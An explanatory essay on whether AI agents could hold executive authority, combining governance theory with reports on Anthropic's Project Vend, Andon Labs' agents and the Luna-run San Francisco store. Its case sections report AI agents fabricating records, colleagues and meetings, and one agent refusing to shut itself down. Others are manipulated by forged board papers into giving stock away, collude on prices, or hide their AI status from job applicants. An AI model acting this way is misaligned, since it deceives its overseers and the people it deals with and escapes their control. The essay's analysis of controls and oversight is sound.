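# Could an AI system hold executive authority in a company?

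## What executive authority is and what would make an AI's hold on it credible

Executive authority is a standing set of decision rights over a company's money, people and direction, held under a board of directors. A decision right is the recognised power to make a given kind of decision for the company, such as buying software, dismissing a salesperson or closing a product line. Until recently, only people held such rights, alone or in committees. Some companies now let AI agents spend money and choose staff. These agents are AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. Whether one could hold full executive authority depends on how good the systems are and how companies divide up the power to decide.

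### Who may decide what

Where a large company has many shareholders, they mostly do not run it themselves. They vote on a few matters, among which *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen 1983), a classic economic account, names board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new share issues. The rest goes to the board, which delegates most of the running of the business to its officers (the chief executive, the chief financial officer and so on) but keeps the rights to approve and monitor major policies and to hire, fire and pay the people at the top. Officers then delegate narrower rights to managers.

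Companies put the limits of executive authority in writing. A reserved matter is a decision that the board or the shareholders keep for themselves, and listed companies often publish a list of these. Moonpig Group's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026) covers strategy, the selection of the chief executive and chief financial officer, large-scale redundancies, and contracts or borrowing above £12 million. The board of PayPoint, a British payments company, also keeps smaller decisions. PayPoint's *Matters reserved to the Board* includes decisions on any lawsuit above £0.5 million.

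The authority matrix, which sits below the board's own list, sets out who may approve which decisions and up to what amount. At both companies, only the board can approve changes to it, so even a Moonpig chief executive with wide spending power cannot raise their own limit. This restriction is easy to overlook when the executive is software. An AI agent with permission to edit the system that stores the approval limits would, in practice, have a power that neither company gives its chief executive.

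### The four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen split a decision into four steps: initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out the chosen proposals), and monitoring (measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so Fama and Jensen group those steps as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control.

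Fama and Jensen claim that when the people who manage decisions do not bear much of the financial result, the organisations that survive give control of those decisions to other people. The owner of a corner shop can do all four steps alone because, unlike a manager spending shareholders' money, the owner risks their own. The separation applies to each decision, so a division head can propose a new warehouse and approve a subordinate's hire, as long as nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision. Accountants call the everyday version separation of duties, the rule that one actor may not propose, approve, carry out and check the same transaction. Fama and Jensen cite the auditors' advice that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the customers' payments.

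An AI agent bears none of the financial result of what it does, so on this reasoning it needs the separation at least as much as a human manager does, and perhaps more. In Fama and Jensen's account, human ambition does a lot to reinforce formal hierarchy. Colleagues watch one another because their own prospects depend on it, and outside directors guard their reputations as experts because a scandal would hurt their prospects elsewhere. An AI model has no career to protect in that sense. The company that sells the model does have a reputation, but it has so many customers that one firm's bad purchase would hardly affect it. Oversight of the AI would therefore depend mostly on the formal controls.

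### Formal and real authority

One person often has the right to make a decision while another makes it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority", and they built a small model of how different people can come to hold them.

A superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at the start, some of them very bad. With probability E the superior learns what each is worth and picks her favourite, which brings her a profit of B. If she learns nothing but the subordinate has found out (probability e), she accepts his suggestion. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how well his preferences fit hers. Her expected payoff, before she counts the cost of her own inquiries, is

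E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The product (1 − E) × e is the chance that the subordinate in effect decides. The superior has good reason to rubber-stamp his choice, because she knows less than he does and would probably pick something worse if she overruled him.

As an invented example, suppose a human subordinate has the answer 60 percent of the time and the superior looks properly into half of the decisions. The subordinate's choice prevails in 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of cases. Now suppose an AI system takes the subordinate's place and has the answer 95 percent of the time, while the superior, who receives far more proposals than before, looks into one in ten. The AI's choice prevails in about 86 percent of cases, even though the authority matrix hasn't changed. Whether the superior is better off depends on α. If α is 0.9 in both arrangements, she gets 0.87 of B with the AI and 0.77 with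 the human. If α is 0.5, she gets 0.53 with the AI and 0.65 with the human. The break-even point is an α of about 0.72, or somewhat lower once she counts the effort she saves. A company that lets real authority shift to an AI is therefore betting on how well the system's choices fit the company's interests, which it may never have measured.

Real authority can drift to an AI system without anyone planning it. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that move real authority down the hierarchy while formal authority stays where it is. These include overload and urgency, and a fast, prolific AI system easily produces both. They remark that directors who get involved only once the documents arrive usually end up rubber-stamping the annual report. A manager who opens an AI-drafted memo listing three suppliers an hour before the deadline is in a similar position. She can choose among the three, but she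 had no part in the larger decision of which three to list from the thirty on the market.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the argument to language models and adds the role of the company that supplies the model. The supplier fixes some of the model's leanings in training, and a customer cannot undo them by adjusting prompts and workflows. Park gave either-or business scenarios to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that instils values such as honesty and harm avoidance. After that training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were at least about as rigid. Only the Llama comparison isolates the effect of the training, since outsiders have no access to earlier versions of the commercial models from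 before it. Park grants that the constraints that rule out some legitimate advice are there to rule out harmful advice. Still, a company that relies on such a model for its options takes on some priorities that it did not choose and cannot renegotiate.

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving a subordinate *formal* authority is that people put more work into finding things out when nobody can overrule them afterwards. This part of the theory applies poorly to AI, since there is no obvious reason to expect an AI agent to research suppliers more thoroughly because it has the final say. The case for giving it formal authority must therefore be based on speed and the human attention it saves.

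### A 40,000 dollar purchase

Suppose a security manager wants to buy compliance software from a new supplier for $40,000 a year. Mattermost, a workplace messaging software company, uses this purchase to explain its approval rules in *Budget*, and the software company GitLab publishes its purchasing process in detail. Together they show a realistic route for such a request.

The manager gets two bids, which GitLab requires for purchases between 25,000 and 100,000 dollars, and files a request. Finance checks the budget and IT checks the software, with a target of two days each. The supplier enters its own bank details, because GitLab's rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the American law on financial controls at listed companies) bar procurement staff from doing so. Procurement negotiates the price. Lawyers spend one to three weeks or more on a new supplier's contract, while the security and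 privacy reviews take four to fourteen days each. The final approvals, the signatures and the purchase order follow, in that order.

If the money was not in the annual budget, Mattermost also requires a functional approver to agree that the company needs the software, and then the finance team to agree that the company can afford it. The software is part of a larger compliance project that includes a $20,000 audit and a $50,000 consulting contract. Each item is below the $100,000 level at which the chief executive must approve, but together they come to $110,000, so the request goes to the chief executive.

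In Fama and Jensen's terms, the manager initiates, the approvers ratify, procurement implements, and finance and the later supplier reviews provide monitoring. We can imagine an AI agent in the manager's place, with the rules unchanged.

| Step | What the AI agent does | Where the rule relies on a human |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Writes the business case and files it | The requester has a staff login, a boss and a job to lose |
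| Two bids | Collects two bids, or twenty, within minutes | The requester picks real competitors and would be ashamed of a sham second bid |
| Related purchases | Files software, audit and consulting separately, perhaps in different sessions | Somebody remembers that the three belong together |
| Specialist reviews | Answers every question at once and at any length | Requests arrive at a human pace, so reviewers have time to read them |
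| Approvals | Waits for a functional and a financial approver | The approvers form a judgement independently of the requester |
| Signature | Stops | The signatory is a named person |
| Bank details | Leaves them to the supplier | Nobody can use one login to both choose the payee and enter the account |
| Renewal | Reports on how well its own purchase worked | An identifiable person has to defend the purchase |

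The most visible gap is the authority to sign contracts. Mattermost's *Company Agreements* names the few people who may sign, and lets only the chief executive sign contracts whose terms could affect the company's financing or a merger. GitLab's *Procurement Guide* tells staff to immediately report any contract signed without authority. But this gap is also the easiest to hide, because a human can spend thirty seconds signing whatever the agent gives her, which leaves her with formal authority but very little real authority.

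An AI agent's speed is a worse problem. Suppose the company gives the agent the manager's old approval limit of 50,000 dollars per purchase. Twenty-five purchases of 40,000 dollars would commit the company to a million dollars without breaching that limit. An agent might make them in an afternoon, while a human manager would need months and colleagues would ask questions along the way. A limit per transaction was a tolerable control for human managers because their slowness also capped the total. For an AI agent, someone has to set that cap in writing, as an amount per week or per project. Mattermost's adding-up rule is a start, and Moonpig's £12 million ceiling likewise covers a series of related commitments. Both work only if a person, or software other than the agent, adds up the commitments.

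Checks on an AI also need to be independent. If the finance reviewer asks an AI assistant to check the request, and the assistant runs on the same model as the agent that wrote it, the matrix shows two actors, but they may share the same blind spots. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), the American accounting bodies' joint committee on internal control, sees a place for AI in checking AI, but has independent models do the cross-checking. It also advises companies to treat an AI's output as a claim that needs validation, and to give every AI system a named owner who has the authority to change it and answers for the results. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the amount of human review and segregation of duties should depend on the risk of each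 use. This guidance is sensible for an AI that works under a manager, but it is less clear how it would apply to an AI that *is* the manager, because COSO assumes that a person owns the AI system.

### From adviser to officer

An AI system can hold several positions between tool and executive. An adviser has no formal authority, though it may have a great deal of real authority. An agent with a budget may commit the company on its own within set bounds, for instance by restocking a shop within a weekly spending limit. An officer holds a standing set of rights across money, people and direction, answers to the board, and can delegate to others. An officer has more than a higher spending limit, because it also ratifies other people's proposals and starts things that nobody asked for.

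*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) uses "authority" to mean which decisions an agent may make and "autonomy" to mean how independently it makes them in practice. An agent with wide authority may still ask for approval at every turn, while one allowed to make a single small decision may never consult anybody. More autonomy doesn't always improve results. In the paper's simulated beer supply chain, it helped the companies near the production end and harmed those near the customer, and its overall link with cost was weak. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, with the agent taking responsibility for more of the work at each level, up to interpreting the goal, but a human still owns the goal at all five. A chief executive does more than this, often proposing the strategy that the board approves. Authority can also be partial. *Adaptive AI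 Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models it as a weight between 0 and 1 on the AI's recommendation.

### The four tests

An AI's hold on a decision right is credible only if it passes each of four tests.

Competence means that the system makes a given kind of decision at least as well as the person who would otherwise make it, over a period long enough for rare and expensive mistakes to show up. Competence at one kind of decision, such as pricing snacks, is weak evidence of competence at a very different kind, such as choosing a finance director.

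Legal power means that the law and the company's own rules let the decision count as the company's. The purchasing agent lacked this power when a signature was needed, so a human signed. This test also covers who may legally be a director or officer and whether outsiders can rely on what the agent agrees to.

Keeping within limits means that the system spends only what it is allowed to, decides only the subjects assigned to it and follows the required procedures, even when doing otherwise would get the job done faster. The company also has to be able to verify this. A spending cap in the bank's payment system holds even if the agent ignores its instructions, so it is more reliable than a cap written only in those instructions.

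Answerability requires that a person or body answer for the result and that the company be able to take the authority back. A board can cancel formal authority with a resolution, but real authority lies with whoever has the information, and if nobody on the staff can still do the work, the board's right to dismiss the system is of little use. Naming an owner can also fall short. An owner who has time to read only one in a hundred of the agent's decisions is only formally answerable, and would be taking the blame for choices that somebody else's software made.

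### Who expects AI chief executives

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects to lose his job to an AI system. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When the host, the economist Tyler Cowen, assumed he meant parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing" (excerpted in Cowen, *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, 2025).

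Altman's estimate of a "small single-digit number of years" was for AIs to run 85 percent of one sizeable division of OpenAI. He gave no date for an AI taking over as chief executive, saying only that an AI will "clearly" do the job better than he does someday.

Cowen was the more doubtful of the two, but only mildly. He expected billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs in about two and a half years, around spring 2028. The chief executive's job seemed trickier to him because its public side matters more and more. Altman replied that he would keep making the public appearances while the AI made the decisions. It is odd to call that arrangement an AI chief executive. It is close to having a human sign off on a machine's decisions, and it leaves open who would answer to the board when a decision went wrong.

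Altman was confident about the AI's competence ("maybe the AI is pretty good pretty soon"), but he sells the technology, which is a reason for some skepticism. His caution about acceptance is more credible because it runs against his interest. He said that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, even where that is irrational, and that society and company staff may take much longer to get comfortable with the idea.

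## Spending and pricing: the shop that Claude ran for Anthropic

Altman was imagining an AI at the head of a large company. In 2025 Anthropic gave one of its Claude models a much smaller business to run, a shop in its San Francisco office that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets stacked on top and an iPad for checkout. Buying and pricing snacks are among the smallest decision rights in a company. Most mistakes cost little, show up within days and are easy to undo, so an AI agent that can manage any budget should be able to manage this one.

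Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to find out what goes wrong. Axel Backlund, one of its founders, said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that any adult could run a vending machine. He added that a simple program that reorders whatever sells would do it reasonably well.

### Phase one: no approvals and no price floor

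Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, covers about a month of trading by an agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its starting instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to earn profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was also not to order much more than the shop could store, which was about thirty of each product. Andon Labs staff would restock the shelves for an hourly fee.

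Claudius could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. It decided by itself what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and the published part of its instructions sets no approval limit or minimum price. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers without telling it, so its buying power was partly simulated. It did control prices, and its pricing decisions caused much of the damage to the business.

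An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Claudius also gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and gave some items away. It offered 25 percent off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, an item that costs $3 and lists at $4 earns nothing. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, saying that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

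Claude did some things well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual products, started a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused requests for harmful goods. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please whoever was writing to it. In Aghion and Tirole's model this would be a low α, since the agent's choices suited the customers better than they suited the owner.

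At the end of March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and wrote that it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then tried to email Anthropic's security staff many times, made notes of a meeting with them that never took place, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set this off. A purchasing agent that falsely claims to have signed contracts would be a serious problem for a company that relied on its notes.

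### Phase two: better records and three cities

Anthropic then moved the shop to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that Claudius got a customer records system, an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing prices and delivery times, and payment links so it could collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a human had to make every purchase. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London. A separate agent called Clothius took over custom merchandise.

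Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Margins still varied widely by product. Stress balls earned more than 40 percent, while hats with the shop's own brand lost 50 percent apiece, and Anthropic is not entirely sure why they were so cheap.

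The profits came late. At the end of August, Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reported seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, six different models and more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff.

It is hard to say which change turned the business around, because Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions while the shop was open. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of haggling, so part of the better margin may have come from customers haggling less rather than from Claude bargaining more firmly.

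### Seymour Cash, the AI manager

Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent named "Seymour Cash" with the title of CEO. Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it in a Slack channel. In one message, Cash said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50 percent. In the same message, it reported $2,649.20 of revenue against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

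In principle, this is the separation that Fama and Jensen recommend, with Claudius proposing and Cash ratifying. After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. Cash also rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly eight in nine. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund usually costs a shop more than a discount does, since a 25 percent discount on a $4 snack gives up $1 and a full refund gives up $4. Much of the generosity had probably just moved to refunds and store credits, which the targets did not cover.

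A good manager would also have approved most of the requests if most were sensible, so Cash's high approval rate does not prove that it was lax. Anthropic does not publish a count of the requests that should have been refused, but it was still unimpressed and wrote that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

Its explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that Claudius proposes 100 bad discounts. A reviewer with different weaknesses might miss one in five and let 20 through, while a reviewer that finds the same hard-luck stories convincing would let nearly all 100 through. COSO's advice to use independent models for cross-checking seems well founded here, though nobody ran the shop with a manager built on a different model to see how much better it would do.

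The CEO's decisions were the weak part of the hierarchy. Andon Labs ran two operations agents under an AI CEO for months and never saw an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the CEO. But the two levels at times made each other worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence", though firmer instructions eventually stopped most of this. Andon Labs noticed that its agents were wordier and more grandiose with one another than with customers. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to process some refunds, one AI CEO wrote at length in its reasoning about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks.

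Clothius worked out better than Cash. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had its own job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. At least in this shop, dividing the work between two copies of a model helped more than having one copy approve the other's decisions.

### Why written procedure did more

Anthropic names the requirement to follow procedures among the changes that helped most. In phase one, Claudius would answer a product request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, it had to research both before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic.

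| Control | Where it sat | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery check before a quote | Claudius's instructions, with research tools | Claudius following the instruction |
| Purchase cost beside each item | The inventory system | Claudius using a figure it could always see |
| Payment before ordering | A tool for making payment links | Claudius sending the link first |
| No means of paying suppliers | The limits on Claudius's tools | A human looking properly at each purchase |
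| Approval by Seymour Cash | A second agent on the same model | Cash judging better than Claudius |

The procedures gave Claudius facts it had previously guessed at, while Cash mostly added another opinion based on what Claudius told it. Knowing a supplier's actual price protects against selling at a loss much better than a message about discipline does.

Procedures also last. In phase one, a good argument persuaded Claudius to stop offering discounts, but it brought them back within days because nothing preserved the lesson. Anthropic compares checklists to institutional memory, and an agent that forgets its own resolutions needs them more than a human shopkeeper does. Taking payment first also protects the shop even when Claudius has misjudged the customer.

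A customer could still talk Claudius out of most of these controls. The only one Claudius had no way to override was its lack of a payment tool.

### Contracts, impostors and a boardroom coup

Claudius and Cash were naive about the law. An employee proposed that the shop fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, an American law that bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled the plan. The manager's approval had not caught the problem because neither agent had checked whether the deal was legal.

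When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone. After a colleague pointed this out, it added that the CEO would have to approve.

The agents were just as unsure about who held which office. In a vote on what to name the new AI CEO, one employee claimed, without evidence, to vote on behalf of a whole part of the organisation. Claudius accepted the votes, mistook the vote for an election of the CEO, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people running the project had to give it back to Cash. Andon Labs reports that another of its agents created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

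In November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders try the shop. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal hosted it in the paper's newsroom for three weeks, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished her account. She began with the phase-one version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Futurism, Claudius started with $1,000 and needed human approval for its orders, but later could spend up to $80 at a time without it.

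Claudius kept to its rules when only a few colleagues were in the chat. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one cited a fake company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved orders for a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. A person was supposed to approve any order over $80, and a PlayStation costs several times that, but it still arrived. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

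After a week Stern switched to the phase-two version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had Cash in charge. Cash ended the giveaway, and Claudius went back to refusing discounts. Then a reporter produced forged company papers in which a board suspended Cash's approval powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, and after the two discussed it, Cash accepted the decision and everything was free again.

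Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, filled up. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions. These explanations may well be right, but an agent with a perfect memory would still have needed something to check the papers against, and nothing in Stern's account suggests that either agent had a list of the real directors.

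Claudius and Cash inferred who was in charge from the conversation, so anyone in it could change their conclusion. A manager whose own authority rests on a chat message is a weak safeguard. A company can fix this fairly simply by keeping the register of who may make which decisions outside the agents' control, and having the software check it before acting on any claim of authority.

### Giving money away without spending any

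An $80 limit on orders does not stop an agent from setting the price of the whole stock to zero. Authority matrices mainly cover spending, and a human shop manager who gave away the inventory would soon be reprimanded. An AI agent that controls prices also needs a limit on price cuts.

The most expensive example comes from Andon Labs, where an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "happy hour". It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. In an alert, the agent described the $1,000 as a major cash injection and estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue.

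Nobody lost that money. A customer asked whether the scheme was viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, and it cancelled the orders. In another case, someone impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a human had to approve the final purchase, which prevented a loss. Andon Labs blamed a flaw in how its software identified people, but also sensibly concluded that it could not foresee every such flaw, and kept the human approval step.

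### The machines in 2026

By June 2026 Andon Labs was much more confident. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He offered no figures, and he has a product to promote. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs opened the platform behind its businesses to others in September, and that its own San Francisco shop is losing money.

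A test by about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine is better evidence, although it covered a single event. They asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter that named senior staff, the kind of document that had been used to oust Seymour Cash. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time.

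Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and Petersson joked about a self-preservation instinct. But Lichtenberg doesn't say that the journalist had any authority over the agent, and an agent that shut down for anybody who asked would be as easy to depose as Cash was. The owner still needs an off switch that works without the agent's consent.

Generosity may soon stop being the typical fault. Vending Times (2026) reports that in a simulated contest between newer models, the agents coordinated prices and broke their agreements with one another.

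### The four tests for small purchases

By late 2025, agents of this kind were competent at routine buying and pricing with honest customers. This is fairly easy to check because the decisions are small and frequent, and after a few hundred sales it is clear whether prices cover costs. But an agent can also make one bad decision that affects all of its sales at once, such as setting prices to zero or declaring a happy hour. A good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when someone tries to fool it.

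Project Vend hardly tested an AI's legal power to make contracts. Humans placed the real orders, and the customers were mostly colleagues who were unlikely to sue over a cancelled deal. But the onion contract and the security job show that an agent allowed to buy snacks may try to make other kinds of agreement. A company should therefore list the kinds of contract its agent may enter, and have the purchasing system reject the rest.

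The agents did badly at keeping within limits that were only instructions. Andon Labs saw them hand out discounts after it had explicitly told them not to. A minimum price built into the checkout would have stopped the worst of the giveaways. The growth in refunds under Cash suggests that a company should also cap the total value an agent can give away in a week, whether as discounts, refunds, credits or free goods. If only discounts are capped, the agent may give away more in other forms.

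Withdrawing Claude's authority was easy because Anthropic and Andon Labs controlled the software and no one's livelihood depended on the shop. Supervision took more work. With seven machines, Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation but not all of the agents' reasoning and messages to each other, so it used other AI systems to review those. These systems saw only short stretches of the material at once and often could not tell whether an agent's statements were true. Backlund expects companies to stop using human checks altogether once agents work a thousand times faster than people.

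Anyone who wants to know why a price changed will have to look in the checkout records rather than rely on the agent's explanation. When an Andon Labs founder asked who made sure that prices were fair, one agent invented a pricing team with a compliance officer and a rule that two members review every change, and it gave four names when pressed.

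## Hiring and firing: the San Francisco store managed by an AI called Luna

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Unlike Claudius, which had no authority to employ the security officer it tried to recruit, Luna had a say over staff. It hired three people and later recommended dismissing one of them. Staff decisions are harder to hand to an AI than decisions about snack prices, because a bad hire may take months to show, a small shop hires too rarely for anyone to judge the manager by its average results, and a wrongful dismissal mainly harms the worker.

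### What Andon Labs handed over

Andon Market is a boutique in the upscale Cow Hollow district that sells books, candles, prints, games and its own branded merchandise. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to open a shop there and run it at a profit. It chose the products, prices and opening hours, came up with the brand, found an artist to paint a mural and recruited the employees. It watches the shop through security cameras and does the rest of its work by email, phone and company card. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says that Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer".

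Luna claimed in *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post Andon Market published 13 days after the store opened, that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It listed some changes to the staff schedule and that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. It took broken tools and strategic doubts to people at Andon Labs, whom it called "the Board". On whether it could fire employees, it wrote "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly". It also wrote that if the store failed, the failure would be its own.

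Luna's formal authority was narrower than that. It could order greeting cards freely, but it told Sherwood News that it needed the board's approval for large capital spending, policy changes and even a change in store hours. It also said that a member of Andon Labs' staff approved certain financial matters. Both claims come from Luna, and Andon Labs' agents have invented colleagues before, so neither is strong evidence.

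Andon Labs formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, Fortune (2026) reports. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote at the launch, adding, "For now." Luna's "technically yes" was therefore wrong. It could advise Andon Labs to end someone's contract, but it had no legal power to do so itself. Its claim to own the outcome was even weaker, since every dollar it lost belonged to Andon Labs.

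### Hiring over the phone

Luna advertised the jobs on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web reports that it offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Plenty of human shop managers hire as fast. Luna also turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience. That reason is defensible, though the students may have been the only applicants who knew that an AI ran the store.

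Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants". Withholding this information makes sense as a recruiting tactic, but it is wrong because Luna did so expecting applicants to care. Someone who would turn down the job because the manager is an AI has a strong interest in knowing that before the interview.

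The silence seems to have been Luna's own idea. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, describes it as Luna's choice and lists it among the experiment's notable behaviour problems. Anyone who hires for a company also speaks for it in advertisements and interviews, and a spending limit doesn't control what they say. Andon Labs could have addressed this problem by having software add a fixed sentence to each advertisement that Luna could not change.

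### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an August article in The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.

The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts and, on a day working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The same employee bought food for personal use on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

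Accounts differ on how Luna handled lateness. The Next Web writes that it issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports that Luna answered "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals by staff. TechFeed also reports 27 late arrivals and no warnings, but its count includes Andon Labs' café in Stockholm as well as the shop. The count may have ended before the warnings began, or people at Andon Labs may have issued them. The lab later cited a written warning, so somebody had issued at least one by the summer.

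Andon Labs staff eventually intervened, telling Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to the prompt quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found its handbook and proposed a warning. TechFeed describes this as only a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls it a formal one.

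A researcher then told Luna that the employee had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole history, listed the lateness, the breaches of the spending rules, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and went ahead with the dismissal in July. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human delivered it.

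Reports differ on which of Anthropic's models Luna was running on by then. The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 is more likely, since The Star quotes Andon Labs' own post at length, and Luna may have started with Sonnet 4.6.

### Did an AI fire a human?

Andon Labs said the case was, to its knowledge, the first in which an AI boss had fired a human employee. Perrigo (2026) reported it in TIME under the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The claim that the AI fired the employee looks weaker when we consider each part of the dismissal separately.

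| Part of the dismissal | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the attendance rule | Luna |
| Noticing the pattern and opening the case | Andon Labs staff |
| Pointing out the earlier warnings | Andon Labs staff |
| Proposing dismissal | Luna, after first proposing a warning |
| Ratifying the proposal | Andon Labs staff, who also had Luna's milder alternative |
| Ending the employment and telling the worker | Andon Labs staff |

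Andon Labs held formal authority throughout, but it is harder to say who held real authority. Petersson said that the lab would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that this one was neither. If the reviewers checked only for those two things, Luna's recommendation determined the outcome, and the headline is closer to the truth than the table suggests.

The lab's prompts were leading. The lab asked Luna whether an employee was really the right fit, and when Luna suggested a warning, the lab replied that people had already tried warnings. Most managers would take that from a shop's owner as a hint to fire the employee. Anthropic suspected during Project Vend that Claude was too willing to please whoever was writing to it, and in this case the writer was Luna's boss. Asking Luna the same question about a punctual worker would have shown how much the wording influenced its answer.

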